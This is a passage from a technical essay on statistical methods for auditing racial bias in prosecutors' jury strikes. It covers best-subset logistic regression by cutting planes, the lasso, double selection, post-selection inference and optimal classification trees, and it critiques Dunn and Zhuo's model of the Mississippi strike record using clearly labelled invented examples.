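Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, set out the mathematics. Let yᵢ be 1 if the prosecution struck juror i and −1 if it did not, and let xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₚ be the juror's p recorded features. The task is to choose an intercept b and weights w₁, …, wₚ that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(b + w₁xᵢ₁ + … + wₚxᵢₚ))) + (1/2γ)(w₁² + … + wₚ²)

while at most k of the weights differ from zero.

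The first sum is the logistic loss. For each juror, it adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model gives a juror a 90% chance of being struck, that juror's term is 0.11 if the strike happened and 2.30 if it did not. Minimising this loss without the other two parts of the problem would be ordinary logistic regression.

The second part is a ridge penalty, which grows with the size of the weights and is heavier when γ is smaller. One benefit is that coefficients stay finite even when there is separation. In the earlier invented example of ten jurors with a certain feature, none of them struck, moving the coefficient from −5 to −15 lowers the loss by less than 0.02, while the penalty on it grows ninefold.

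Allowing only k nonzero weights makes the model sparse, but it also makes the problem hard to solve. There are about 895 billion ways to choose 11 features from 65. A computer that fitted a thousand models a second would need about 28 years to try them all.

### An invented example

The following record covers 400 jurors and three features: whether the juror knows the defendant, whether the juror has a convicted relative, and whether the judge questioned the juror individually. The judge individually questioned everyone who answered yes to either of the first two questions.

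| Knows defendant | Convicted relative | Questioned individually | Jurors | Struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 100 | 10 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 | 90 |

The strikes depend only on the first two features, each of which multiplies the odds of a strike by nine. Individual questioning adds nothing once both are in the model. With so few features, it is easy to compute the logistic loss of every subset (without the ridge penalty).

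| Features in the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 277.3 |
| Knows defendant, or convicted relative | 244.3 |
| Questioned individually | 229.7 |
| Questioned individually and one of the others | 224.0 |
| Knows defendant and convicted relative | 203.6 |
| All three | 203.6 |

The best single feature is individual questioning, but the best pair leaves it out, so a method that changes one feature at a time can't find both. Forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the most useful one, begins with individual questioning and therefore picks the wrong pair. Backward selection starts with all three features, drops individual questioning because its coefficient is zero, and finds the right pair. If it then has to reduce the pair to one feature, it misses the best single feature because it has already dropped it.

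The lasso, a popular alternative, replaces the limit on the number of features with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets some weights to exactly zero. In its usual form, which first puts all features on a common scale, the lasso never selects the right pair here. A heavy penalty leaves only individual questioning, and a lighter one leaves all three features. Individual questioning stays in because one weight on it can partly replace two weights on the other features, which lowers the penalty.

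An exact search would return the best subset at either size, but at size one that subset is a single feature that had no influence on the strikes. The search optimises prediction, so the best short list of predictors can include a proxy for the real reasons.

### How cutting planes find the best subset

Bertsimas and colleagues write the choice of features as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each feature j has a variable sⱼ, equal to 1 if the model may use the feature and 0 if not. Let c(s) be the lowest value of loss plus penalty that a model can reach with the permitted features. Computing c(s) for one subset takes only an ordinary regression. The task is then to find the s with the smallest c(s) among those with at most k ones.

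The method works because c extends smoothly to values of sⱼ between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 allows the feature but doubles the ridge penalty on its weight. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the extended function is convex, or shaped like a bowl. A plane that touches a bowl at one point lies on or below it everywhere, so fitting a single subset gives a lower limit on c for every other subset, called a cut.

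The slope of the plane has a simple meaning for yes-or-no features. In the direction of feature j it equals

−(γ/2) × (actual strikes − predicted strikes)²

where both counts cover only the jurors who have feature j. If the current model already predicts the right number of strikes among jurors with a convicted relative, the slope is zero and adding that feature can't help. If the model is far off for those jurors, adding the feature might help a great deal.

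The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Fit a starting subset, such as the one the lasso chooses, and compute its cut.
2. Find the subset of at most k features with the lowest value that all the cuts so far allow. This value is a lower bound on c for every subset.
3. Fit that subset. The smallest c found so far is an upper bound on the best possible value.
4. Stop if the two bounds meet. Otherwise add the new subset's cut and return to step 2.

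Each cut is exact at the subset that produced it, so the search can return to a subset only when the bounds have met. Since the number of subsets is finite, the algorithm must end with the best one. *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017) contains the same result for linear regression. Programs usually accept a small gap between the bounds, and the version in *Sparse Regression* (2019) includes a tolerance for this. If a time limit ends the search early, the gap shows how much better an undiscovered subset could be.

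The ridge penalty strongly affects how fast the gap closes. In the invented example, suppose the search starts from individual questioning alone, with γ = 1. The value of c is 233.0, and the model predicts 125 of the 140 strikes among jurors who know the defendant. The slope for knowing the defendant is about −112, and by symmetry the slope for having a convicted relative is the same. The cut gives a lower bound of 12 for the pair of these two features, so far below the true value of 208.0 that it rules out almost nothing. With the much heavier penalty of γ = 0.01, the bound for the same pair is 263.4, close to the true value of 264.4.

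Bertsimas and colleagues saw the same dependence on γ in their experiments, and an even stronger effect of sample size. They simulated data with 1,000 features, of which 30 mattered. The algorithm needed thousands of cuts and reached its three-minute limit when there were few observations, but finished in seconds with fewer than twenty cuts when there were many. In one run they followed closely, it found the best subset early and spent most of its time proving that nothing better existed.

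The simulations also show the exact method's main advantage over the lasso. As the sample grew, both methods found the 30 true features, but the lasso kept adding false ones and the exact method did not. However, the conditions were favourable. The data contained every relevant feature, the true weights were all the same size, and the simulations added no extra noise. The accompanying theorem assumes statistically independent features with a bell-shaped distribution, which yes-or-no answers about accusations, relatives and acquaintances clearly do not have.

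On real data the advantage depends on the number of features. For 1,145 lung cancer patients with 14,858 gene measurements each, the exact method distinguished two types of tumour using 50 genes, with an AUC of 0.982, while the lasso used 171 genes and had an AUC of 0.987. On seven smaller data sets the two methods usually performed about equally well. One of these, a collection of 4,601 emails with 58 features, has dimensions closer to those of the Mississippi record. The exact method kept 55 of its features and the lasso kept 57, and the lasso had a slightly higher AUC. Bertsimas and colleagues say that data sets with so few features reveal little about subset selection methods.

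A later paper, *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022), combines cutting planes with a different loss function that is easier to compute, and reports a substantially faster search than other methods.

### Whether the software proves its answer

Optimal Feature Selection is a product of Interpretable AI, a company that Dunn co-founded and where both Dunn and Zhuo work. Dunn and Zhuo describe the module as "exact sparse regression" in *iai*, the company's package for the R programming language. The package is open source, but the software that does the search is proprietary, so outsiders can't read the code that chose the features.

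*Develop More Accurate Machine Learning Models with MIP*, a presentation by Bertsimas and Zhuo (2020), is more specific. It lists the steps of the cutting-plane algorithm and says that the product uses Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, "in the exact approach". This wording implies that the product can also run in some other way. When the product runs with the solver and the bounds meet, it certifies that the subset is the best one.

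Dunn and Zhuo call their feature selection on the Mississippi record exact, but they name no solver and report neither the remaining optimality gap nor the value of the ridge penalty. Readers therefore have to trust that the 11 features are optimal. This probably matters little for race, which the software ranked among the most important features at every subset size from 1 to 20. If the search missed a slightly better subset, that subset would be unlikely to leave out such a strong predictor, though it could well contain different minor features.

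Even a subset of features proven to be optimal is optimal only for the sample used to choose it. *Cost-Sensitive Best Subset Selection for Logistic Regression* (2023) reports how often an exact search picked the same features when the data changed slightly. The authors measured sample size by events per variable, the number of cases with the rarer outcome divided by the number of features. At the highest level they tested, 17.91, less than 1% of the features the exact method selected were uninformative, compared with 11% for a simple method that ranked features one by one. The exact method's selections were fairly stable only at that level, and only when the recorded outcomes contained no errors. The authors recommend their procedure for data with at least 17.91 events per variable.

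The Mississippi record falls well short of this. The 89 trials contain 571 strikes by the prosecution, or about 9 for each of the 65 features the reporters coded. Dunn and Zhuo trained on 70% of the jurors, which would include about 400 strikes, or 6 per feature. A different random split could easily have produced a somewhat different list.

Dunn and Zhuo criticise stepwise selection as subjective and write that an optimal, data-driven approach "would not have these issues". They are right about p-value cut-offs, which an exact search does not need, but the analyst still decides which facts to code as features, how heavy to make the ridge penalty, and how to choose k.

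### Dunn and Zhuo's model of the Mississippi strikes

Dunn and Zhuo followed the reporters' data processing, kept only strike-eligible jurors and set aside 30% of them as test data.

Dunn and Zhuo used five-fold cross-validation to choose the number of features, testing every number from 1 to 20. This procedure divides the training data into five parts, fits a model on four of them, measures its AUC on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. The average AUC rose at first and peaked at 11 features. The final model, with 11 features, had an AUC of 0.815 on the test data.

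The table lists the features in the model's order of importance. The odds ratios are the exponentials of the printed coefficients.

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Also in APM's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror accused of a crime | 5.751 | 314 | Yes |
| Juror is Black | 1.259 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Family member accused of a crime | 1.461 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Knows the defendant | 1.497 | 4.5 | Yes |
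| Medical condition that would make serving difficult | 4.346 | 77 | No |
| Would not impose the death penalty | 8.455 | 4,700 | No |
| Hesitates about the death penalty | 3.237 | 25 | Yes |
| Leans towards the defence | 3.853 | 47 | No |
| Same race as the defendant | 0.313 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Family member in law enforcement | −0.360 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Gave no answers during questioning | −0.158 | 0.85 | No |

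The model contains all seven features that APM Reports found, plus four new ones: a medical condition, refusal to impose the death penalty, a leaning towards the defence, and silence during questioning. Dunn and Zhuo consider the longer list more complete. They point out that a model that includes hesitation about the death penalty should also include outright refusal, which is a stronger reason for a strike.

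Separation may explain why the reporters' procedure missed a juror's refusal to impose the death penalty. If the prosecution struck every juror who refused, the stepwise rule would have dropped that feature in its first round, while an exact search could keep it. The same may be true of medical conditions.

Silence during questioning is a much weaker addition, lowering the odds of a strike by only about 15%. Dunn and Zhuo give no standard errors for any of the coefficients. They describe the four new features as "significant", but in this model the word can only mean that the search selected them, which is not a test of statistical significance.

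#### The odds ratio for race

The coefficient of 1.259 for Black jurors corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.5, but it has to be interpreted together with the coefficient for "same race as the defendant", which is also in the model.

When the defendant is Black, a Black juror has both features and a white juror has neither. Their log odds differ by 1.259 + 0.313 = 1.572, so the Black-white odds ratio is about 4.8. When the defendant is white, the Black juror has only the first feature and the white juror has only the second. The difference is then 1.259 − 0.313 = 0.946, and the odds ratio is about 2.6.

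The same-race feature therefore works as an interaction term that the reporters built by hand. Dunn and Zhuo correctly say that a logistic regression cannot discover interactions, but their model and the reporters' model both contain this one. In their reanalysis of O'Brien and Grosso's data on North Carolina capital trials, Mitra and Roy also found a wider racial gap in strikes when the defendant was Black.

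The 3.5 cannot be compared with the reporters' 6.67 to conclude that a better choice of features halved the effect of race. The reporters used ordinary logistic regression, while Dunn and Zhuo used a ridge penalty, which pulls every coefficient towards zero by an amount that depends on γ. Dunn and Zhuo do not report γ, so readers cannot undo the shrinkage to recover the estimate that the same 11 features would give without a penalty.

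However, the other coefficients suggest that the regularization was light. Few jurors can have refused to impose the death penalty, since the question arises only in capital trials, and heavy regularization would have kept the weight on such a rare answer below 8.455. If the regularization was light, shrinkage would explain only a small part of the difference, and the rest would come from the four added features and the smaller training sample, among other things. The Black-white odds ratio is also not 6.67 in every trial, because the reporters' model included the same-race feature.

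The very large odds ratios are not very reliable as measurements. The model gives a white juror with a past accusation and no other listed feature at least a 98% chance of being struck, but by the reporters' count, the prosecution struck only 60% of white jurors with a past accusation.

#### The intercept

The printed intercept is −0.820. For a juror with none of the 11 features, this implies a strike probability of 1/(1 + e^0.820), or about 31%. That is surprisingly high, since prosecutors struck only 24% of all eligible jurors and 11% of white ones.

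An ordinary fit could not have produced this intercept. When the intercept is not penalized, as in the formulation by Bertsimas and colleagues, the average predicted probability in the training data equals the actual strike rate. The printed model predicts a strike probability of at least 21% for a white juror and at least 48% for a Black juror. About a third of the eligible jurors were Black, so the average prediction would be at least 30% even if every juror had the most favourable answers.

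Class weighting is a likely explanation. Analysts often give the rarer outcome more weight so that both outcomes count equally in the fit. In the 89 trials, the prosecution struck 571 eligible jurors and did not strike 1,849, so equal weighting would multiply every juror's odds of being struck by 1,849/571 ≈ 3.24 and add about 1.18 to the intercept. Subtracting 1.18 from −0.820 gives −2.00, or a strike probability of 12%, which fits the record much better. Dunn and Zhuo do not mention class weights, so this is an inference from their numbers.

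Multiplying all the odds by the same factor leaves the odds ratios unchanged but changes the probabilities. In a trial with a Black defendant, the printed model gives a strike probability of 31% for a white juror and 68% for a Black juror if neither has any other listed feature. After the correction, the probabilities are 12% and 40%, and the ratio between them rises from 2.2 to 3.3. Estimating strike probabilities from the printed coefficients would therefore overstate both probabilities and understate their ratio. The AUC doesn't change, because it depends only on how the model ranks jurors.

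### The model without race

Dunn and Zhuo then removed both features that depend on the juror's race, "juror is Black" and "same race as the defendant", and ran the selection again. This tested whether race was in the model only as a proxy for other recorded features. If it was, the new selection should predict strikes about as well as the original.

The test AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.672. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of this size. Thirty percent of the eligible jurors is about 730 people, and the prosecution struck about 170 of them. From these counts, a standard formula gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.02.

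The other recorded features therefore cannot replace race as a predictor, though an unrecorded feature correlated with race could produce the same fall. By the rough calculation from the 225 trials, race alone has an AUC of about 0.74 and ranks jurors better than the best model Dunn and Zhuo built from the other recorded features.

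## What the selection of race as a feature does and does not show

Dunn and Zhuo conclude that race was "a significant factor in the decision making of the State". They acknowledge that the selection of race is "not alone evidence of bias" and treat the fall in AUC as further support. But feature selection and AUC both measure how well a model predicts strikes, while the conclusion is about how prosecutors decided whom to strike.

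### Prediction and explanation

A regression can predict an outcome or estimate how one feature relates to it. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, argue that machine-learning methods solve the prediction problem and that users go wrong when they interpret the coefficients as estimates of how features relate to the outcome. They give the example of a model that predicts wages, where they consider it tempting but unsafe to treat the weight on race as a measure of discrimination.

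The exact search also optimises prediction. Its 11 features are at best the optimal list of that size for one training sample, which doesn't show that they were the prosecutors' reasons. The number of features was also chosen for prediction, so it doesn't show how many facts mattered. Prosecutors may have reacted to thirty facts, some only slightly. Each extra coefficient adds estimation error, so leaving out a weak but real influence can improve predictions for new jurors, and cross-validation can therefore lead to a list that omits it.

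### What the fall in AUC shows

An unrecorded feature could explain why the AUC fell when race was removed. Suppose a prosecutor ignores race and strikes 80% of jurors who distrust the police and 5% of everyone else. If 60% of Black jurors and 8% of white jurors distrust the police, he will strike 50% of Black jurors and 11% of white jurors, almost exactly the Mississippi rates. Suppose also that nobody recorded this distrust and that no recorded feature other than race predicts strikes. A model with race would then have an AUC of about 0.74, and a model without it would do no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. This fall is larger than the one Dunn and Zhuo found, although race played no part in the decisions.

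In the example, such an explanation requires distrust to be 7.5 times as common among Black jurors and to multiply the chance of a strike by 16. A single trait that strong would probably have left some trace in the answers the reporters coded. But several weaker traits could add up to the same effect, and the AUC test cannot detect them.

### How a proxy can hide race

Conversely, race may influence decisions without being among the selected features. A proxy that is related to the decisions only through its imperfect correlation with race will seldom cause this. Suppose a record covers 200 Black and 200 white jurors, and 95% of each group live on their own side of town. The prosecutor strikes half of the Black jurors and a tenth of the white ones. Neighbourhood would fit the strikes better than race in fewer than one in a hundred such records.

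The risk is greater when the proxy also carries information of its own. In the next invented record, a prosecutor assumes that Black people from the east side of town favour the defence. He strikes 60% of them and 10% of everyone else, including white people from the east side.

| Neighbourhood | Race | Jurors | Struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | Black | 100 | 60 |
| East | White | 10 | 1 |
| West | Black | 50 | 5 |
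| West | White | 240 | 24 |

Ordinary logistic regressions on these 400 jurors give the following results.

| Features in the model | Loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 213.3 | 0.50 |
| Race | 183.9 | 0.72 |
| Neighbourhood | 169.9 | 0.76 |
| Race and neighbourhood | 168.3 | 0.77 |

An exact search for the best single feature selects neighbourhood. Adding race lowers the loss by only 1.6, with a p-value of 0.07, so APM Reports' final cut-off of 0.05 would exclude it. BIC would also exclude race, but AIC would keep it. Dunn and Zhuo's test also fails here, because removing race lowers the AUC by only about 0.01.

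Yet race made a large difference for jurors from the east side. Neighbourhood also mattered, but only for Black jurors. This pattern is hard to detect with the regression because only ten white jurors live in the east, and because an additive model has the same odds ratio for race on both sides of town. Comparing the races within the east side gives strike rates of 60% and 10%, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand.

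An audit in which the software leaves race out does not clear the decision-maker, particularly if the record includes features such as neighbourhood or occupation. Mullainathan and Spiess make the same point about house prices. Their model did not use the number of dining rooms, but this does not show that dining rooms are unimportant to the price.

### How stable the selected features are

Mullainathan and Spiess also tested how much a list of selected features depends on the sample. They randomly divided homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey into ten parts of about 5,000 each, then fitted a lasso with the same penalty to each part to predict house values from 150 features. Each model left out more than half of the features, but the selected features varied across the ten models, with few stable patterns. The models still predicted about equally well, as measured by R-squared.

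As in stepwise selection, correlated features such as the number of rooms and the floor area can substitute for each other. In an ordinary regression with both, large standard errors would show that the data cannot separate their effects, but a list of selected features doesn't show this.

The coefficients of the remaining features also depend on which features were left out. In a house-price example from a textbook chapter, *Extending the Least Squares Algorithm*, the coefficient for the number of bedrooms is negative when the model includes floor area and positive when it does not.

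Exact selection reduces the instability only if the features predict the outcome well. Chen, Taeb and Bühlmann (2020), in *A Look at Robustness and Stability of ℓ1- versus ℓ0-Regularization*, simulated 100 data sets, each with 100 observations and 30 features, of which five mattered. They counted how often each method selected each feature. When the signal had twice the variance of the noise, best-subset selection was more stable than the lasso. When the signal had a tenth of the noise's variance, both methods had difficulty telling real features from useless ones, and the lasso was somewhat better at including the real ones.

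Race ranked high at all twenty subset sizes that Dunn and Zhuo tried, but these are not independent confirmations, because all twenty models use the same training jurors and an accident of that sample would affect all of them. A better check would be to draw many new samples from the record, repeat the selection on each and count how often it includes race. Race is such a strong predictor that it would very likely be selected consistently, but silence during questioning is a much weaker predictor and might well not be.

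### Best-subset selection and the lasso in noisy data

Dunn and Zhuo treat stepwise selection and the lasso as approximations to the exact search, best-subset selection. In simulations by Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, best-subset selection consistently predicted better than the other two methods. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) responded in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, disputing that the exact method is always preferable. (Robert Tibshirani invented the lasso.)

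The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance that the features explain divided by the variance that they do not. If the ratio is r, even a perfect model can explain only r/(1 + r) of the variance. The earlier simulations used ratios from about 2 to 10, so the features could explain between 67% and 91% of the variance. Hastie and colleagues consider this unrealistic because, in their experience, 50% is rare for noisy observational data and 20% may be more typical. They therefore tried ratios from 0.05 to 6.

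| Observations | Features (relevant ones) | Ratio above which best subset beat the lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (5) | About 1.22 |
| 500 | 100 (5) | About 0.42 |
| 50 or 100 | 1,000 (5 or 10) | Often none up to 6 |

The two thresholds in the table are for moderately correlated features. Stronger correlation usually raised the threshold.

Best-subset selection does worse than the lasso in noisy data because it compares so many subsets that some fit well by chance. It picks the subset that fits best and then estimates its coefficients without shrinking them. The lasso shrinks its coefficients towards zero, which reduces the error from a bad choice of features. When the signal is strong, bad choices are rare and the shrinkage itself becomes the larger source of error.

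Forward stepwise selection predicted about as well as the exact method throughout. It had done poorly in the earlier simulations because Bertsimas, King and Mazumder used AIC, rather than separate validation data, to choose its number of features. The best method overall was the relaxed lasso, which selects features with the lasso and then undoes some of the shrinkage. The published version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?* (2020), adds that best subset and forward stepwise tend to select fewer features.

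Hastie and colleagues' results have some limits. They stopped the solver after three minutes for each subset size, which may have worsened the exact method's results on the largest problems. They simulated linear regression and measured prediction, and they note that measuring whether a method finds the right features might give different results. Their best-subset method also had no ridge penalty. Bertsimas and colleagues add one, partly for stability in noisy data. In *Sparse Regression*, they report that exact selection with this penalty does well on both accuracy and false detections across noise levels.

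Jury strikes probably belong at the noisy end of this range. O'Brien and Grosso's statewide model of North Carolina strikes had an R-squared of 0.22. If the measure carried over to logistic regression, that would correspond to a ratio of about 0.28, which is below both thresholds in the table. But the Mississippi model was trained on far more jurors per selected feature than the simulations had observations per selected feature, which should help the exact method, and Dunn and Zhuo probably used a ridge penalty. The simulations therefore don't show that the lasso would have predicted these strikes better, but they do weaken the argument that a model deserves more trust than a stepwise one simply because it came from an exact search.

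### Double selection

Like selection by p-value, the lasso and the exact search can drop a confounder that predicts strikes only weakly. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, propose a procedure called double selection. They developed it for the effect of a "treatment", such as a policy, on an outcome. With race in place of the treatment and strikes as the outcome, it works as follows:

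1. Use the lasso to select the features that predict a juror's race.
2. Use the lasso again to select the features that predict strikes, leaving race out.
3. Fit an ordinary regression of strikes on race and every feature selected in either step.

The analyst may add other features in the last step if there is a reason to think they matter.

The procedure works because the bias from omitting a feature is roughly the product of the feature's effect on the outcome and its association with race. Suppose all features are on a common scale and the lasso misses any relationship weaker than 0.1. Selection on the outcome alone may drop a feature with an effect of just under 0.1 even if its association with race is 0.8, which produces a bias of nearly 0.08. Double selection would select this feature in the first step. A feature missed in both steps has two relationships weaker than 0.1, so the bias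 from omitting it is below 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Belloni and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100 observations and 200 possible control features. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they tested the true value of the treatment effect at the 5% level, so a valid test should reject it about 5% of the time. The table gives the rejection rates in their baseline design.

| Variation in the treatment explained by the features | Variation in the outcome explained by the features | Rejections, single selection | Rejections, double selection |
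|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20.5% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 0% | 98.7% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

(The features can explain none of the outcome and still be confounders, because here their direct effect cancels the effect they have through the treatment.)

Single selection fails almost completely when the features explain most of the treatment. In a jury record, this would mean that a juror's answers nearly determined the juror's race. That is unlikely for questions about relatives and past accusations, so the rows with 20% are probably more relevant, and the damage is likely much smaller. A record with detailed addresses might be closer to the other two rows.

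Belloni and colleagues also applied double selection to a study by John Donohue and Steven Levitt, who had concluded that legal abortion reduced crime in the United States. The original estimate for violent crime used eight control features and was −0.129, with a standard error of 0.024. Double selection from 251 possible controls gave −0.087 with a standard error of 0.181, which is compatible with no effect or an effect in either direction. The most important new control was the abortion rate at the start of the period. By contrast, the odds ratio for race in Smith's models of the North Carolina strikes barely depended on the list of features.

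Double selection keeps race in the final model whether or not it predicts strikes well, so a proxy can't replace it. In the invented record of east and west, the final regression would contain both race and neighbourhood. A logistic regression would give an odds ratio of 2.0 for race, with a 95% interval from about 0.96 to 4.1. This is still a poor summary of what the prosecutor did, but it shows that the data are compatible with a large racial effect, which a list containing only neighbourhood does not.

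The method can select only recorded features. The first step is also more likely to select features closely related to race, including consequences of race that an auditor may not want to adjust for. The published theorem concerns linear regression, so an auditor who relies on it would estimate the racial gap in percentage points instead of as an odds ratio.

### P-values and intervals after selection

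The usual formulas for p-values and confidence intervals assume that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data. If the analyst used the data to choose the model, the formulas can fail in two ways.

A search for predictive features favours those that fit the data well by chance. Among 60 independent features with no influence on strikes, the smallest p-value will typically be around 0.01, so anyone who sees only the selected feature will think the evidence for it is good.

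The other problem concerns features that the analyst always meant to study, such as race in an audit. The estimate for race depends on which confounders the search keeps. It is about right in samples where the search keeps an important confounder, but shifts in samples where the search drops it. Belloni and colleagues plotted 10,000 such estimates from single selection and found a distribution with two humps, whereas ordinary confidence intervals are based on a single bell curve. Mullainathan and Spiess cite work by Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher, who identified conditions under which no method can reliably estimate the distribution of coefficients after selection.

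Sample splitting deals with the first problem. The analyst selects features on one part of the data and computes coefficients, p-values and intervals on the other part, which had no influence on the choice. However, estimating on only half of the data makes standard errors about 1.4 times as large, and a different split may produce a different list of features.

Selective inference uses the same data to select features and to test them, but corrects for the selection. It measures how unusual a result is among only those samples in which the procedure would have selected the feature. Suppose an analyst keeps a feature only if its p-value is below 0.05, and the feature has a p-value of 0.036. If the feature has no effect, 5% of samples would pass the cut-off and 3.6% would give a result at least this extreme. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.036/0.05, or about 0.7, so the result is no longer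 evidence of an effect. For lasso or best-subset selection, the set of samples is more complicated, but the principle is the same.

A strong result remains significant after this correction. O'Brien and Grosso's statewide interval for race in North Carolina, 1.93 to 3.51, implies a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. Even if they had kept race only because its p-value was below 0.05, the corrected value would be about 6 in a billion. Luck in the search is therefore a very small concern for race, though it is a serious one for minor features.

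Neither correction restores a confounder that the search dropped. Both give valid results for the coefficient of race in the selected model, which may differ from its coefficient in a model with all the relevant features. An analyst needs double selection, or a list of confounders chosen in advance on legal and practical grounds, to address that problem.

Dunn and Zhuo used their test data only to measure the AUC, but they could also use it to calculate valid confidence intervals. They would fit an unpenalized model with the 11 features to the 30% of jurors whose data were not used in feature selection. With about 170 strikes in that group, the 95% interval around an odds ratio of 3.5 for race would be roughly 2.4 to 5.2 at best.

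## Optimal classification trees and the juror subgroups they found

A logistic regression without interaction terms gives race a single odds ratio, so it cannot show whether the racial gap was wider among some jurors than among others. Dunn and Zhuo looked for such differences with a classification tree, which sorts people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, with each answer determining the next question. Each question is called a split, and each final group a leaf. The tree makes the same prediction for everyone in a leaf. In a tree of jury strikes, the prediction is the share of the leaf's jurors whom the prosecution struck, or "struck" if that share is above one half.

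A question further down a decision tree applies only to people who gave particular answers higher up. A feature can therefore matter in one branch and be absent from another, and the analyst doesn't have to guess in advance which features interact.

### Why choosing one split at a time can fail

Most software builds trees with CART (classification and regression trees), a procedure from 1984. CART tries every feature on the whole group, makes the split that best separates the two outcomes, and then repeats this on each of the two new groups. It never goes back to change an earlier split. Once the tree is large, CART prunes splits that add too little, starting from the bottom.

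CART usually measures separation by Gini impurity. For a group of n people, of whom a share p had the outcome, the impurity is n × 2p(1 − p), which is zero when everyone had the same outcome. Counting wrong predictions works badly when choosing one split at a time, because a useful split can leave the count unchanged. Suppose the prosecution struck 20 of 100 jurors, and a feature divides them into 50 with 20 strikes and 50 with none. The best guess for both halves is still "not struck", so there are 20 errors before and after the split. The impurity falls from 32 to 24, so the split counts as progress under that measure.

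Gini impurity doesn't help when two features matter only together. In the following invented record, prosecutors prefer jurors with relatives in the police, except when the defendant is a police officer.

| Defendant is a police officer | Juror has a relative in the police | Jurors | Struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 | 80 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 20 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 80 |

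Half of the jurors in each row of the table are under 30. Prosecutors strike 110 of the 200 younger jurors and 90 of the 200 older ones. The pattern in the table is otherwise the same in both age groups.

A split on the defendant's job leaves a strike rate of 50% on both sides, and so does a split on police relatives. Neither lowers the impurity at all. A split on age lowers it from 200 to 198, so CART begins with age. Within each age group the other two features again look useless. If CART stops there, it makes 180 errors among the 400 jurors. A tree that asks about the defendant's job and then about police relatives makes only 80. (A logistic regression without interaction terms would also fail, because it would give both features a coefficient of zero.)

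CART can also reach 80 errors if the analyst lets it keep splitting without any gain and it happens to choose the right features. But it then needs eight leaves instead of four, because age stays at the top, and pruning from the bottom cannot remove that split without removing the splits below it. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) describes this as the general weakness of such methods. After a poor split near the top, a tree may need many more splits to undo the mistake.

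### Optimising the whole tree

Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn proposed in 2017 to choose all the splits together. Their method, Optimal Classification Trees, looks for the tree that minimises

(share of people misclassified) + α × (number of splits)

while every leaf contains at least a set number of people. The analyst sets the penalty α, usually by cross-validation, and a larger value gives a smaller tree. With α = 0.01, the good tree in the police example has an error of 0.20 and three splits, for a total of 0.23. The total is 0.46 for the tree that splits only on age and 0.50 for no splits at all.

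Bertsimas and Dunn wrote this as an integer program. The analyst first fixes a maximum depth, the largest number of questions on any path. A tree of depth four has room for 15 splits and 16 leaves. For yes-or-no features, the main unknowns are

- aⱼₘ, which is 1 if split m asks about feature j and 0 if not (a split may ask about one feature at most, and the penalty counts only the splits in use);
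- zᵢₜ, which is 1 if person i ends up in leaf t (each person belongs to exactly one leaf);
- cₜ, which is 1 if leaf t predicts a strike.

Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if person i has feature j. The sum Σⱼ aⱼₘxᵢⱼ is then the person's answer to the question at split m. If leaf t lies on the "yes" side of that split, the program requires

zᵢₜ ≤ Σⱼ aⱼₘxᵢⱼ

and if it lies on the "no" side,

zᵢₜ ≤ 1 − Σⱼ aⱼₘxᵢⱼ

so nobody can land in a leaf that their answers do not lead to. The number of errors in a leaf, Lₜ, has to satisfy

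Lₜ ≥ (struck jurors in leaf t) − n·cₜ

Lₜ ≥ (accepted jurors in leaf t) − n·(1 − cₜ)

where n is the total number of jurors. If the leaf predicts a strike, the first condition has no force, and the second makes Lₜ at least the number of accepted jurors. Because the program minimises the total, Lₜ is never larger than it has to be.

The program grows quickly. Dunn and Zhuo trained on roughly 1,700 jurors, so a tree of depth four would need about 27,000 variables for zᵢₜ alone. With only ten yes-or-no features, Hu and colleagues counted 1,000 possible trees up to depth two, 5.3 million up to depth three and nearly 10²¹ up to depth four. The problem is also NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every data set.

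Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues report in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) that Bertsimas and Dunn's tests of their 2017 program on simulated data covered only sets of 100 rows or trees of depth two, and that on larger problems the solver did not reach a proven optimum. Hu and colleagues add that some trees printed in the 2017 paper are "clearly suboptimal", but they could not find out why because the code was not public.

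### The local search used in practice

The commercial version of the method gives up the proof in exchange for speed. Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Survival Trees*, describe the search:

1. Start from a randomly generated tree.
2. Visit its nodes in random order. At a split, try to delete it or to replace it with the best alternative. At a leaf, try to add a split.
3. Keep any change that lowers the total of error and penalty.
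4. Stop when no single change lowers it further.
5. Repeat from other random trees and keep the best result.

In the police example, the result depends on the tree the search starts from. If it starts from a tree with no splits, the search adds a split on age, which lowers the total from 0.50 to 0.46. No single change then lowers the total further, so the search stops at twice the best possible value. If it starts instead from a tree that splits on the defendant's job and then, on one side only, on police relatives, the total begins at 0.37, and one more split completes the best tree at 0.23.

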